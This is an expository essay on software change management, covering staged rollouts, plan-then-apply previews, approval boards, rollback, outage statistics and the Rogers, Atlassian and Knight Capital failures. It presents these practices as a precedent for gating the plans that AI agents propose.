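# Staged rollouts and change management in software operations as a precedent for gating AI-generated plans

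## How a software change reaches users, and the four gates on its way

Change management is the part of software operations that controls how changes reach a service people are already using. Its best-known technique is the staged rollout, in which the operator gives a new version to a small share of servers or users, watches the measurements, and widens the share only if they remain acceptable. Large online services have worked this way for more than a decade. AI systems can now plan a series of actions and carry them out on real computers, and some of the people who build and study these systems want to put those actions through the same controls.

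A change is any alteration to a running service: new code, new configuration, new data that the code reads, or a command that an operator types. Configuration means the settings a program reads when it starts or while it runs, such as how many requests one customer may send per minute. Editing a setting leaves the program itself unchanged, but Google engineers Klein, Betser and Monroe (2014), in *Making “Push on Green” a Reality*, count configuration changes as rollouts with the same potential to cause failures as any other. Some settings can reach further than code does, because running programs pick them up without a restart, and an edit meant for one program can affect many.

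Their recipe for adding a feature illustrates this. Engineers write the new code behind a setting that is disabled by default and release it, so users notice nothing. They add the setting to the configuration files, still off, then turn it on for a few instances of the service, and later for the rest. Including cleanup, the process has nine steps and can take many months. Users first see the feature when someone edits the setting, without any new code being released. Engineers call such a setting a feature flag. If the feature causes problems, the operator can turn it off without reinstalling the old version, according to guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

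Data belongs in the definition for much the same reason. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing a change on a small amount of live traffic, lists configuration and data among the components a deployment may include, and typically none of them has been exposed to real users' input before. A deployment can also include changes its author didn't write. Klein and his co-authors note that a new version picks up other teams' changes to shared libraries, which are as likely to break the service as a local edit. In Google's experience, changes trigger a majority of incidents.

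### One change, from its author to every user

Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at AWS, wrote a walk-through of the company's release process in 2020, and AWS (2021) attached it to comments for NIST, the US standards agency. The walk-through is the company's own account of its typical practice, which varies by team.

Suppose a developer fixes the way a service handles mistyped addresses. Another member of the team must read and approve the fix before it joins the main copy of the code, and the release software blocks unreviewed changes. The reviewer judges whether the code is correct and safe to release, including whether existing alarms cover it, whether it depends on anything not yet released, and whether the team could undo it. No one has to act on the fix after that, so the review is normally the last time an engineer looks at it before customers get it.

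The pipeline, the series of automated steps that carries a change forward, then compiles the code, tests it in isolation and installs it in a series of test environments called alpha, beta and gamma. Gamma imitates production (the live system that customers use) as closely as the team can manage, including the same alarms. Infrastructure-only changes go through the same full set of integration tests as code changes. In the InfoQ interview *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, Liguori explained that these changes need the full tests because a different storage or routing layer can unintentionally alter how a service behaves.

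The change then goes to production in stages. AWS divides its infrastructure into Regions and each Region into Availability Zones, groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that one failure does not spread. In 2020 it had 24 Regions and 76 zones, and deploying to them one at a time could have taken weeks, so the pipeline works in waves of growing size. The first wave covers one Region with little traffic, a zone at a time. The second covers a busy Region, where customers are likely to use every path through the new code. After that, AWS's sample pipeline deploys to three Regions together, then up to twelve, then the rest. Each wave begins with "one box", a single machine that typically serves at most ten percent of the requests in its Region or zone. The other machines follow in batches of no more than a third.

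The pipeline waits between stages, a period engineers call bake time. A typical pipeline waits at least one hour after each one-box stage, twelve hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later wave. Some faults are slow to appear, particularly when few people are using the service, so the pipeline can also require a minimum number of requests before the change moves on. The whole process takes about four or five business days. If the error rate, response time or health of the machines crosses a limit at any point, the deployment system automatically restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has started investigating.

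Other people's changes do not have to wait for this one to finish. Liguori told InfoQ that production might consist of a hundred separate deployments, with a hundred changes moving through them at once. A team can shorten the waits for an urgent fix if very senior engineers scrutinise it, but the fix still goes through every step.

Some operators leave more of these decisions to people. In the Google service that Klein and colleagues describe, the engineer on call received a request for each rollout and decided whether to withdraw a version that failed its tests. The team managed 12 to 20 rollouts a month by hand in 2012. In 2014, with software doing most of the mechanical work, it managed 160 a month.

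### The four gates

A gate is a check that a change must pass before it goes further. Automated tests are gates too, but they run on copies of the service. Four other gates control changes to the live service.

| Gate | Question it answers | Who or what decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | Should we make this change at all, and is it safe to release? | Someone other than the author |
| Preview (plan-then-apply) | What exactly will the tool do to the real system? | A person or an automated rule, reading the tool's list of actions |
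| Staged exposure (canary release) | Does the change do harm in real use? | Measurements from the few servers or users that have it, set against the rest |
| Reversal (rollback) | Can we get back to where we were, and soon enough? | An alarm, or the engineer on call |

The address fix did not go through a preview, a gate used mainly for infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, databases and disks a service runs on. The usual example is HashiCorp's tool Terraform. Engineers describe the infrastructure they want in a text file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool then reads the current state of the existing infrastructure, compares it with the file, and lists the actions needed to make the infrastructure match the file. Producing the list changes nothing. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes the actions as creating, updating or destroying resources,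 and a separate "apply" step performs them. A small edit to the file can mean destroying a database and creating an empty one in its place, and the list lets reviewers see this before it happens.

Reversal acts after a change is already out, but it still counts as a gate because a change that sets off the alarm goes no further. It also affects how people think about the rest of the process. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google assumes every new release may contain bugs, and that its engineers undo a change first and investigate second, without anyone taking it as a criticism. Undoing a change can be difficult, for example when the new version came with a new database layout that the old program was not written to use.

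Staged exposure limits the blast radius, meaning how much of a system, or how many users, one fault can affect. In Google's example, a version fails 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to everyone makes 20% of all requests fail, while releasing it to 5% of traffic makes only 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, fail. This assumes that requests are spread evenly and that engineers take equally long to notice the fault in both cases, but it is a fair first estimate of how much a canary release reduces failures.

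A faulty change that reaches users *passed* a gate if the gate examined it and let it through, and *bypassed* the gate if the gate never examined it. Hilton imagines a release that returns errors only to users with an apostrophe in their names. If that release goes to a few servers first, the service's overall error rate hardly changes, so the rollout may well continue, in which case the fault has passed the canary. If an engineer had typed the same change directly into all the live servers, it would have bypassed both the canary and the review. A single change can also pass one gate and bypass another. For instance, a new setting passes review but bypasses the canary if a colleague approves it and it then goes to every server at once. The distinction matters because a fault that passed a gate calls for a better check there, but improving the check does nothing about changes that bypass it.

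### Plans that an AI system writes

An AI-generated plan is a sequence of actions on real systems that an AI model proposes. The program or agent that carries out the plan, which may be the model itself, is called the executor. In an example from Anthropic, its Claude model is asked to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude would plan to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and file it, and might pause to ask for the expense policy if the system flagged a hotel charge. This plan is loose, and the agent revises it as it works.

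Other designs are stricter. *Osprey* (2025) presents a framework for AI agents in safety-critical control systems, such as those of particle accelerators. The model writes the complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. *Osprey* argues that an agent that decides one step at a time leaves people few natural points to intervene before something costly or irreversible happens. Operators can also turn plan approval on or off with a typed command. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) falls somewhere in between. The user approves the plan or sends it back. Once the plan is approved, the agent works with full access to its tools and may have the plan revised if, for example, a failed test reveals a deeper problem. So an approved "plan" may be a fixed list of actions or something closer to a statement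 of intent.

Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for separating the system that plans from those that evaluate and execute. He argues against the picture of a single agent that forms its plans internally, possibly where nobody can read them, and then acts on them. In his "open agency" model, generative models produce many candidate plans on request, independent critics help to select among them, agents with bounded tasks and budgets carry out the chosen plan in increments, and separate monitors guide its revision. He thinks this split makes imperfect methods of getting AI systems to do what people intend more effective, and their failures less catastrophic. These are roles, he adds, and large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. His examples are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. Software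 operations can serve as a working precedent because it already divides the labour in this way, every day and at scale: one person writes a change, another approves it, a pipeline executes it in bounded steps, and alarms determine whether it continues. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, describes a boundary between proposal and execution that turns an agent's work into "a controlled change process". Its main safeguards include approval gates, canary rollout and rollback plans. HashiCorp takes the same position, "The agent can propose. It should not decide", though it sells software for enforcing such a boundary and so has an interest in the idea.

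A small invented case gives the comparison something to work on. The owner of a web shop asks an AI agent to cut the hosting bill, and the agent proposes three steps:

1. Move the web servers to smaller machines, which cost less per hour.
2. Shorten a database timeout, which is how long the shop's software waits for the database to answer before giving up. Stuck requests would then release their resources sooner, and the shop could get by with less capacity.
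3. Delete storage volumes that look unused. These are rented virtual disks, and the hosting company charges for them whether or not anyone reads them.

This plan consists of an infrastructure change, a configuration change and a command that destroys data, with no new code. All three steps are changes in the same sense as the address fix. A competent engineer might well have written the same plan, but the four gates suit some of its steps better than others.

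## What share of outages changes cause

After a large outage, Google's engineers write a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and why. They all use one template, so the company can combine the results, and Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017. The most common trigger, at 37%, was a binary push, which means releasing a new version of a program. Configuration pushes came next at 31%, so these two kinds of change triggered 68% of the outages. Shifts in user behaviour triggered 9% and hardware failures 2%. The rest came from data-processing pipelines, changes at outside providers, gradual loss of performance and capacity management.

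The eight triggers in the table add up to exactly 100%. Google may have found no others, or it may have left rare ones out of the total. If it left some out, the true share for changes is a little lower.

Google also sorts outages by root cause, and changes hardly appear in that breakdown. The largest category is software (41.35%), followed by failures of the development process (20.23%), complex system behaviour (16.90%), deployment planning (6.74%) and the network (2.75%). Deployment planning is the only one of these categories that is plainly about how changes go out, and its share is a tenth of the 68%. Google's data could therefore be cited for either figure as the share of outages caused by changes.

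### Triggers and root causes

A trigger is the event that sets off an outage, and a root cause is the underlying fault without which that event would have done no harm. If a new version of a program crashes on release because of a bug, the push is the trigger and the bug is the root cause. Google would count that outage under "binary push" (37%) in its table of triggers and under "software" (41.35%) in its table of root causes, so the two figures could largely describe the same outages.

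A fault can also sit harmlessly in production for months until some later condition triggers it. Engineers call this a latent defect. The web shop's AI agent, for example, proposed a shorter database timeout, which might work well until the December sales, when heavy load slows the database and orders start to time out. The trigger is then a rise in traffic, so an analyst who counts triggers will not attribute the outage to a change, even though a change introduced the fault.

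In *Incidents* (2019), an engineer's analysis of several hundred production incidents at one company, change accounted for about a third of the harm to customers. Drift, where a machine's actual settings no longer match the intended ones, is a separate category and accounted for about a fifth. In one case, one of a pair of network switches drifted, and nobody noticed until the other broke months later and the drifted one could not take over. Drift often begins when someone edits a machine by hand, which is also a change, so changes arguably lay behind roughly half of the harm.

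Some incidents attributed to bugs also began with a change. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* summarises a paper by Liu and colleagues (2019) on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They studied every high-severity incident between March and September 2018 whose root cause was a software bug. There were 112, around 40% of all incidents in the period. Of the bugs, 21% involved data formats, and many of those began with an update. For example, a service that used to answer an unsuccessful search with an empty list might start returning a "not found" error, which breaks every program that expects the list. An analyst counting triggers would probably have attributed many of these incidents to pushes.

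Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) counted both ways in *Evolve or Die*, using all 103 post-mortems that Google wrote about network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of the failures, a management operation such as an upgrade or a parts replacement was in progress on the section of the network that failed. That is about two thirds, close to the 68% for Google as a whole. When they sorted the same failures by root cause, they found a fairly even split between the equipment that carries traffic, the software that decides where traffic goes, and management operations. Some of the sorting was a matter of judgement. If a link broke during planned maintenance that spare capacity should have made safe, and the network then lost traffic, they attributed the failure to the equipment.

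Counting outages by their trigger is more useful for judging gates, because a gate acts when a change is about to go out. But this count misses latent defects, which a gate also had a chance to catch.

### Older counts, and why hardware faded

The pattern predates the web. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied Tandem Computers systems, which duplicated important parts so that they kept running when one broke. Customers reported 166 failures from more than 2,000 systems over seven months. Gray excluded failures from new products with recurring faults and from unduplicated discs, which left 107. System administration, in which he included operators' actions, configuration and maintenance, accounted for 42% of these and software for 25%. Hardware accounted for 18% and the environment for 14%, according to *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025), an article that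 looks back at his figures.

Gray attributed a failure to maintenance if it happened while maintenance was under way, and he admitted that the evidence was usually circumstantial. Govindan and colleagues applied much the same test three decades later. Gray also thought that customers reported only about half of their failures, and that operators were less likely to report a failure they had caused. If so, the 42% figure is too low.

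*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) is a similar study of three internet services, which it calls Online, Content and ReadMostly. It examined 138 failures that users could have noticed and attributed each one to the first component that failed in the chain of events, counting operators as components. Operator error was the leading cause at Online and Content. Most of the operator errors were configuration mistakes, and they generally arose while operators were changing something, such as upgrading software or replacing hardware. At ReadMostly, where staff made fewer changes from day to day, network problems caused 76% of failures.

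Their data also help to explain why hardware takes up so little of Google's table. At Online and Content, hardware and software components failed more often than operators made mistakes, but users rarely noticed those failures because a spare machine took over. Spare machines do much less to hide an operator's mistake, which tends to be in a file that all or much of the service depends on. So changes account for a large share of outages partly because engineers have become good at keeping services running through other kinds of failure.

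### What counts as a change

*Incidents* gives two quite different figures for the same company. In an earlier sample of just over 100 critical incidents, the engineer found that a change had preceded more than two thirds of them. In the later, larger sample, the engineer sorted incidents by trigger, weighted them by the harm to customers, and got the figure of about a third. The smaller sample covered only certain business functions, so the method of counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, asking whether a change came first is a very loose test, because the company made a few thousand changes every working day. At 3,000 a day, or about two a minute, nearly every incident will have some change just before it, so the result depends on which changes the analyst considers relevant.

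In the larger sample, more than 40% of the incidents, by number, ended on their own while people were still investigating, and nobody knows how many of those followed a change. The post also mentions anecdotal evidence that incidents are rarer on long weekends and holidays, when few people release anything. This evidence would be more convincing if customers used the services just as heavily on those days.

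The most recent share is also for Google. In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024) attribute at least 58% of outages in its data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations, which include upgrading software, adding capacity and repairing hardware. Many firms would not count replacing a broken cable as a change, so they would get a different share from the same events.

None of these counts has a category for changes that someone should have made and didn't. Gray cites a Tandem study in which a high percentage of outages came from known faults whose fixes were available but not yet installed. He notes the contradiction, "never change it and change it ASAP", and reports a consensus that the risk of change was too great. *Incidents* gives a modern equivalent, security certificates, which expire after a set time and can stop a service if nobody renews them. A team that releases less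 often, hoping for fewer outages, may have more outages of this kind.

### What the public hears about

Gray, Govindan and the rest had internal reports, but Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used public sources for *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*. They searched the web for outages at each of 32 popular services, for every month from 2009 to 2015, and read the first 30 results of each search. This produced 1,247 news stories and public post-mortems about 597 outages. The cause of 355 outages remained unknown. Among the known causes, upgrades made up 16%, network problems 15%, bugs 15% and configuration 10%.

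Upgrades and configuration together account for 26%, far below Google's 68%. Part of the difference arises because the 26% is a share of causes, and one outage can have several. The 242 outages with a known cause had 340 causes in total. Upgrades played a part in 54 of these outages and configuration in 34, with 7 involving both. That makes 81 outages (54 + 34 − 7), or a third of the 242.

The rest of the difference probably comes from which outages reach the news and what the reports contain. The researchers recorded only causes given explicitly in the reports, so if a company blamed "a software error" they labelled the outage a bug, even if a new release had introduced the error. They also note that small, short outages may go unreported and that popular services attract more headlines. Power failures and natural disasters tended to cause the longest outages in their data, so they were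 presumably more likely to reach the news than a bad release that an engineer reversed in ten minutes.

Newer public data have some of the same problems. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) combined operators' status pages, some with data up to September 2024, with complaints users posted on outage-reporting sites. They observe that operators rarely publish all their failures. Users miss some too. When GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, failed in July 2020, its staff noticed shortly after four in the morning UTC, but users began complaining only when people in Europe started work.

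Extracting causes from these pages is also error-prone. Talluri and colleagues had three language models read the operators' reports and vote on details such as the service affected and the cause. They treated a type of detail as reliable if the models matched a human reading more than 70% of the time, and otherwise read a year's worth of reports themselves. An error rate near 30% would make the difference between upgrades at 16% and bugs at 15% too small to rely on.

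### From a share to a rate

Even a perfect count of the outages that changes cause is a poor measure of how risky changes are. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 20 outages, 14 of them triggered by changes. Changes then account for 70% of outages (14 ÷ 20), but the outage rate per change is only 0.14% (14 ÷ 10,000), or roughly one change in 700.

If the firm then installs backup power and better network links, and the other six outages no longer happen, the share rises to 100%, although releases are as risky as before. A smaller firm makes 200 changes and has ten outages, two of them triggered by changes. Its share is only 20%, but its rate is 2 ÷ 200, or 1%, about seven times the first firm's rate.

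The number of changes matters just as much when comparing types of change. Liu and colleagues report how often Google performs each type of operation on an average data-centre network. The yearly numbers below are calculated from their averages.

| Operation | Average frequency per network | Roughly how many a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or removing capacity | One per 3.6 months | 3 |
| Upgrading switch software | One per 4 weeks | 13 |
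| Upgrading controller software | One per 2 weeks | 26 |
| Repairing hardware | One per 35 minutes | 15,000 |

They don't give the number of outages each type caused. If repairs caused ten in a year and controller upgrades caused one, repairs would look like the main problem. But each controller upgrade would be more than fifty times as likely to cause an outage (1 in 26, against 10 in 15,000 for repairs), so a sensible operator would check upgrades much more heavily.

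Published records rarely allow readers to calculate the failure rate per change. Govindan and colleagues give a weekly figure for scheduled operations on Google's network but warn against using it to calculate how often operations fail, because their post-mortems record each kind of failure only once and the figure omits some automated operations. *Incidents* calls the failure rate of the company's changes low without giving a number. Gray gives a rate of one critical mistake by administrators per 31 years of running a system, but this is a rate per year, not per change.

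The nearest thing to a trend in the rate comes from Google's data-centre networks. Liu and colleagues counted incidents in which an operation triggered a loss of at least 5% of a network's traffic for at least five minutes. They divided the count by the number of switches, reasoning that the number of operations grows with the size of the fleet. With 2018 set at 1.0, the figure rose to 2.36 in 2019 and was 0.28, 0.23 and 0.27 in the next three years. Google was introducing CAPA, its system of automatic checks on network operations, during this period. The total length of the incidents, adjusted in the same way, fell by 82% between 2018 and 2022. But a single outage can dominate a record like this, and one in 2019 made up 73% of the total length over the five years.

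### The bad changes a gate stopped

A fall in outages may mean a gate is working or that people are submitting better changes. To tell which, an operator needs to know how many harmful changes reached the gate and how many of those it stopped.

In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 changes and 14 change-triggered outages, suppose every change goes through a canary release. If the canary stopped 186 harmful changes and let 14 through, it caught 186 of 200, or 93%. If it stopped only one, it caught 1 of 15, or about 7%. The outage record is the same in both cases. If some of the 14 had instead bypassed the canary, they should not count against it. A full assessment would also count the harmless changes that the canary held up, since these delays take time and tempt people to bypass it.

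It is hard to tell whether a change that never went out would have done damage, though some cases are clear enough. Liu and colleagues describe a faulty program that was supposed to retire the switches in one section of a network but instead listed switches in several. CAPA rejected the request because some of those switches were still carrying traffic. Going ahead would have cut off the machines connected to them. But the researchers say they cannot compile a full list of such near misses because they have no precise way to define a near miss.

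Instead, they reviewed every serious incident triggered by an operation from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that CAPA in its current form could have prevented or lessened 84% of them. This figure is encouraging but probably generous, because Google added some of CAPA's checks in response to these same outages. In a similar exercise in 2003, Oppenheimer and colleagues estimated that more thorough testing of the live system would have helped with 26 of 40 failures at Online. Both estimates rely on hindsight, although Google's engineers do recreate the conditions of past outages to check that new features work.

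An effective gate can also make the danger it guards against look small. The Azure researchers found few configuration mistakes among their 112 incidents, although other studies had found them common. They warn that their sample is biased because Microsoft's tools eliminate many types of bug before release. A manager who looked only at the incidents might conclude that configuration was safe and the checks on it were unnecessary.

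The clean way to settle this would be an experiment that randomly turns the gate on for some changes and off for others. Liu and colleagues argued against one because Google's customers would not tolerate it, and because severe outages are so rare and vary so much in size that the experiment would have to run for several years to produce a reliable answer.

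## Human approval: change advisory boards and peer review

A change advisory board (CAB) is a group outside the authoring team that approves proposed changes, usually at a scheduled meeting. In peer review, a colleague on the same team reads and approves the change, as with the address fix at AWS. Survey researchers mostly favour peer review, but their conclusions are stronger than their data support. Past outages support a narrower point, that both kinds of reviewer can judge only what they are shown.

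### How a board approves a change

Most boards follow ITIL, guidelines that a British government agency developed in the 1980s for running IT services. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* cites a claim by ITIL's owner that at least 90% of the Fortune 500 have adopted it. ITIL sorts changes into three classes so that riskier changes get more scrutiny.

| Class | Typical example | Who approves it |
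| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | A weekly server restart | The board approves the procedure once, and nobody has to approve each use |
| Normal | A new database setting | The board or a change manager, depending on the risk |
| Emergency | A fix for an outage in progress | A few senior managers, quickly, with a full review afterwards |

Suppose the web shop belongs to a retailer with a change advisory board, and an engineer wants to shorten the database timeout. The engineer tests the new setting and files a request for change, which typically explains what will change, why, and how to undo it. Someone then rates the risk, usually based on how likely the change is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. In an example from IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, a major change needs the full board's approval, while the change manager, who runs the process, can approve a less risky one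 alone.

If the request goes to the board, its members discuss it at their next meeting and may ask whether it clashes with another team's plans. Once they approve it, the engineer waits for a change window, a fixed period (often at night) when staff may alter the live system. Afterwards someone checks whether the change worked and closes the request. A white paper from Cisco divides a normal change into fourteen steps, and making the change is the twelfth.

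Standard changes skip nearly all of this. According to BMC, which sells IT service management software, a standard change needs a full risk assessment only when someone creates the procedure, or modifies it after an incident or a change in the business. The approval covers the procedure, not the things it acts on. "Delete storage volumes that nobody uses" could reasonably become a standard change at the retailer, and the board would then never see which volumes an engineer or an AI agent had put on the list.

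### Peer review inside the team

Peer review takes place while the team is still writing the change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), from a research programme that surveys software professionals, recommends it for every change. Two people can also write the change together, with the second acting as reviewer. The team's tools record who wrote the change and who approved it, and they can enforce limits that no reviewer may waive, such as blocking any change that raises computing costs above a set amount.

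A peer reviewer usually reads the edit itself, while a board is more likely to read a description of it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. ITIL 4, the latest version of ITIL, now encourages organisations to let peer reviewers or automated tests authorise changes and to use the board for expert advice on the riskiest ones, according to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, the university's guide for its staff. But peer review needs a colleague with the time and knowledge to read the change properly, and time is harder to find when AI tools multiply the number of changes.

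### What the surveys found

DORA measures a team's performance with four numbers. Lead time, which is the time from finished code to live use, and release frequency both measure speed. The other two are the time the team takes to restore service after a failure and the change failure rate, which is the percentage of changes that degrade the service and need a fix.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017 for their book *Accelerate* (2018). They found that approval by an outside person or board was associated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but was not correlated with the change failure rate. They concluded that external approval "simply doesn't work" to make production systems more stable. Octopus Deploy, which sells release automation software, quotes this passage approvingly in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

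DORA sorted the almost 1,000 respondents to its 2019 survey into elite, high, medium and low performers. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. The data also supported its hypothesis that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release changes in bigger batches, which fail more often.

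The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems, because part of it is true almost by definition. If a board meets every two weeks, a finished change waits a week on average for approval. That wait adds to lead time, one of the four measures used to classify teams as low performers. Low performers were also only 12% of the sample, or about 120 people.

The finding on failures matters more, because boards exist to prevent failures. But respondents estimated their own failure rates, and the published figures are in wide bands. The median is 0–15% for elite, high and medium performers alike, and 46–60% for low performers. The firm in the earlier example, with 14 bad changes in 10,000, would fall in the same band as a firm with 1,400. A measure this coarse could easily miss a large improvement, such as a board cutting failures from 10% to 2%. Finding no effect could also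 mean that boards stop some bad changes and cause about as many by delaying other changes, which would fit DORA's finding about batches.

Failed releases can lead firms to create boards. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, and Octopus Deploy mentions that some firms set up a board after a series of failed deployments. Company size could also distort the comparison. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees perform worse, which it attributes partly to heavy process and partly to systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Large firms are presumably also more likely to have boards, so some of the apparent effect of boards may come from these closely connected systems.

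The Puppet and CircleCI survey, which had over 2,400 participants, provides weaker independent support than it first appears to. Firms with highly "orthodox" approval (committees, several levels of management, fixed windows) were nine times more likely to have a very inefficient process, but the survey defined an efficient process partly as one that needs only one approval and has a mandatory wait of less than two weeks. A firm with several layers of approval therefore counts as inefficient even if every layer is useful.

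Forrester, a research firm, is more sympathetic to change management. In its *The New Change Management*, an analyst reports that effective change management has one of the strongest correlations with availability in the firm's survey. But sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with better availability or with the change failure rate. Surveys by two different organisations have therefore failed to find a benefit from blanket board approval, which is modest evidence that it does little to prevent failures. They are much weaker evidence about boards that see only the riskiest changes.

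### What defenders of boards say

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that in some firms the board rejected none in 2019. Critics take this as proof of rubber-stamping. A defender could answer that engineers who expect questions prepare better requests and withdraw weak ones before the meeting. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful changes the boards stopped.

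The best argument for change advisory boards is that they coordinate work across teams. A board sees every change planned for a given night and can separate two that would interfere with each other, while a peer reviewer sees only one change. DORA accepts this argument. It recommends that boards stop approving individual changes but continue to keep teams informed and advise on decisions that trade business risk against speed.

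Defenders also point to the law. Separation of duties, the principle that nobody should control a process from end to end, guards against both fraud and mistakes. In practice, someone other than the author must approve a change. The security standard for payment cards requires this, as does the risk framework that US federal agencies use. A board satisfies the requirement and leaves minutes for auditors to read. Peer review can satisfy it too, provided the tools keep an authenticated record of each approval. Puppet and CircleCI found that many auditors believe the rules also forbid anyone who writes code from releasing it, although firms can often comply in other ways.

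These are good reasons to keep a shared calendar and a reliable record of approvals, but they don't show that a meeting is a good way to find faults in a change.

### Rogers: a rating that fell after each success

In July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of the core network that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. The following account comes from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, published with some passages redacted.

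Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. But the algorithm that assessed each change lowered the risk level after earlier successes, so it rated later phases as medium and the sixth as low. Changes rated low needed no extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory test.

In the sixth phase, staff cleaning up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the outer parts of the network to its core. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed to the core. Staff deleted it at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, and the core began to fail within two minutes. The core routers had no limit on how much routing information they accepted, so the excess exhausted their processors and memory. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them could not call 911, and Rogers did not finish restoring service until the next morning.

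Rogers' audits of configuration changes did not flag the deletion. Because the change had a low risk rating, it bypassed senior approval and laboratory testing. Xona Partners says the rating was out of line with industry practice, which is to treat changes to this kind of filter as high risk and test them first.

It is hard to say whether a more senior reviewer would have noticed the danger. The request would have shown the removal of one filter, but not the routers' standard configuration, which let the internet's routes through to the core once the filter was gone. A routing specialist might have known this, but a general manager on a board probably would not. A laboratory test would have exposed the problem only if it used a realistic number of routes.

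The algorithm wrongly treated five successful phases as evidence about the sixth, which did something different. Their success was evidence that the team was competent and that those five changes were sound. An algorithm like this would make the same mistake with the web shop's AI agent. If the smaller machines and the shorter timeout both worked well, it would rate the third step, deleting storage volumes, as safer than before, even though the first two steps give no information about whether anyone needs those volumes.

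Rogers has since written a new algorithm, which would have rated the change as high risk. Xona Partners considers it an improvement but notes that it is complex and that its quality can only be judged in use. The case also gives some support to the argument that boards help coordinate changes. Rogers had scheduled several changes for the same window, and engineers at first concentrated on reversing the wrong one. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

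### Atlassian: the right script with the wrong list

Atlassian (2022) published a review of its outage that April. The company, which makes Jira and other workplace software, wanted to use an existing script to remove an old add-on from its customers' sites. The team requesting the deletion gave the team running it a list that identified the sites themselves instead of the add-on on each site. The deletion interface accepted either kind of identifier and gave no warning about whether it was about to delete an add-on or a site.

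The script went through the standard peer review. Reviewers confirmed that it called the right interface in the right way, but they did not check the identifiers. A test in the staging environment, a copy of the live system, could not reveal the error because the customers' identifiers did not exist there. Atlassian then ran the script on 30 live sites, where it removed the add-on with no side effects because those identifiers came from before the mix-up and were the right kind.

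The next run started at 07:38 UTC and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring did not detect a problem because the deletions went through a normal workflow. The first customer complained at 07:46, by which time about 300 sites were already gone, if the script ran at an even pace. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

The script passed review, but the list bypassed it. Reviewers could have caught the mistake by looking up a few of the identifiers, but their process didn't require it, and an identifier gives a reader little clue to what it refers to. The trial run was misleading in much the same way as the five successful phases at Rogers, because it tested the script thoroughly but didn't test the new list, which was just as much a part of the change.

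Atlassian promised several layers of protection against mistaken deletions, including a staged rollout. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had cut the number of services able to delete anything and was preparing a delay before a site's deletion takes effect, neither of which depends on reviewers paying closer attention.

### Knight Capital: nobody checked the eighth server

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC, the US markets regulator, set out its findings about the firm in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

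In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new stock exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. From 27 July its staff installed new code on its eight order-routing servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. That server still had code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated it. Power Peg had also been defective since 2005, when Knight moved the part that counted how many shares it had already traded and didn't retest what was left.

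When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which did not detect when an order was complete and kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in about four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the old function to run on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

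Knight did not have a second technician check the installation, and no written procedure required it. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server. This seems right, but the check would have had to cover the servers. A change advisory board would have seen a sensible plan for a staged installation. A peer reviewer might have questioned the code's reuse of an old setting, but could not have seen that one server lacked the new code. The fault arose when someone carried out the plan incompletely, after any review of the code or the plan would have ended.

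## Plan, then apply: what a Terraform plan can and cannot promise

Atlassian's reviewers approved a script without checking the list of things it would delete. A preview tool works out that list from the real system and shows it before changing anything. Terraform is the most common tool of this kind, with 62% of the market in 2025, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). With infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform, engineers describe servers, networks and databases in text files, and the tool makes the cloud match the files.

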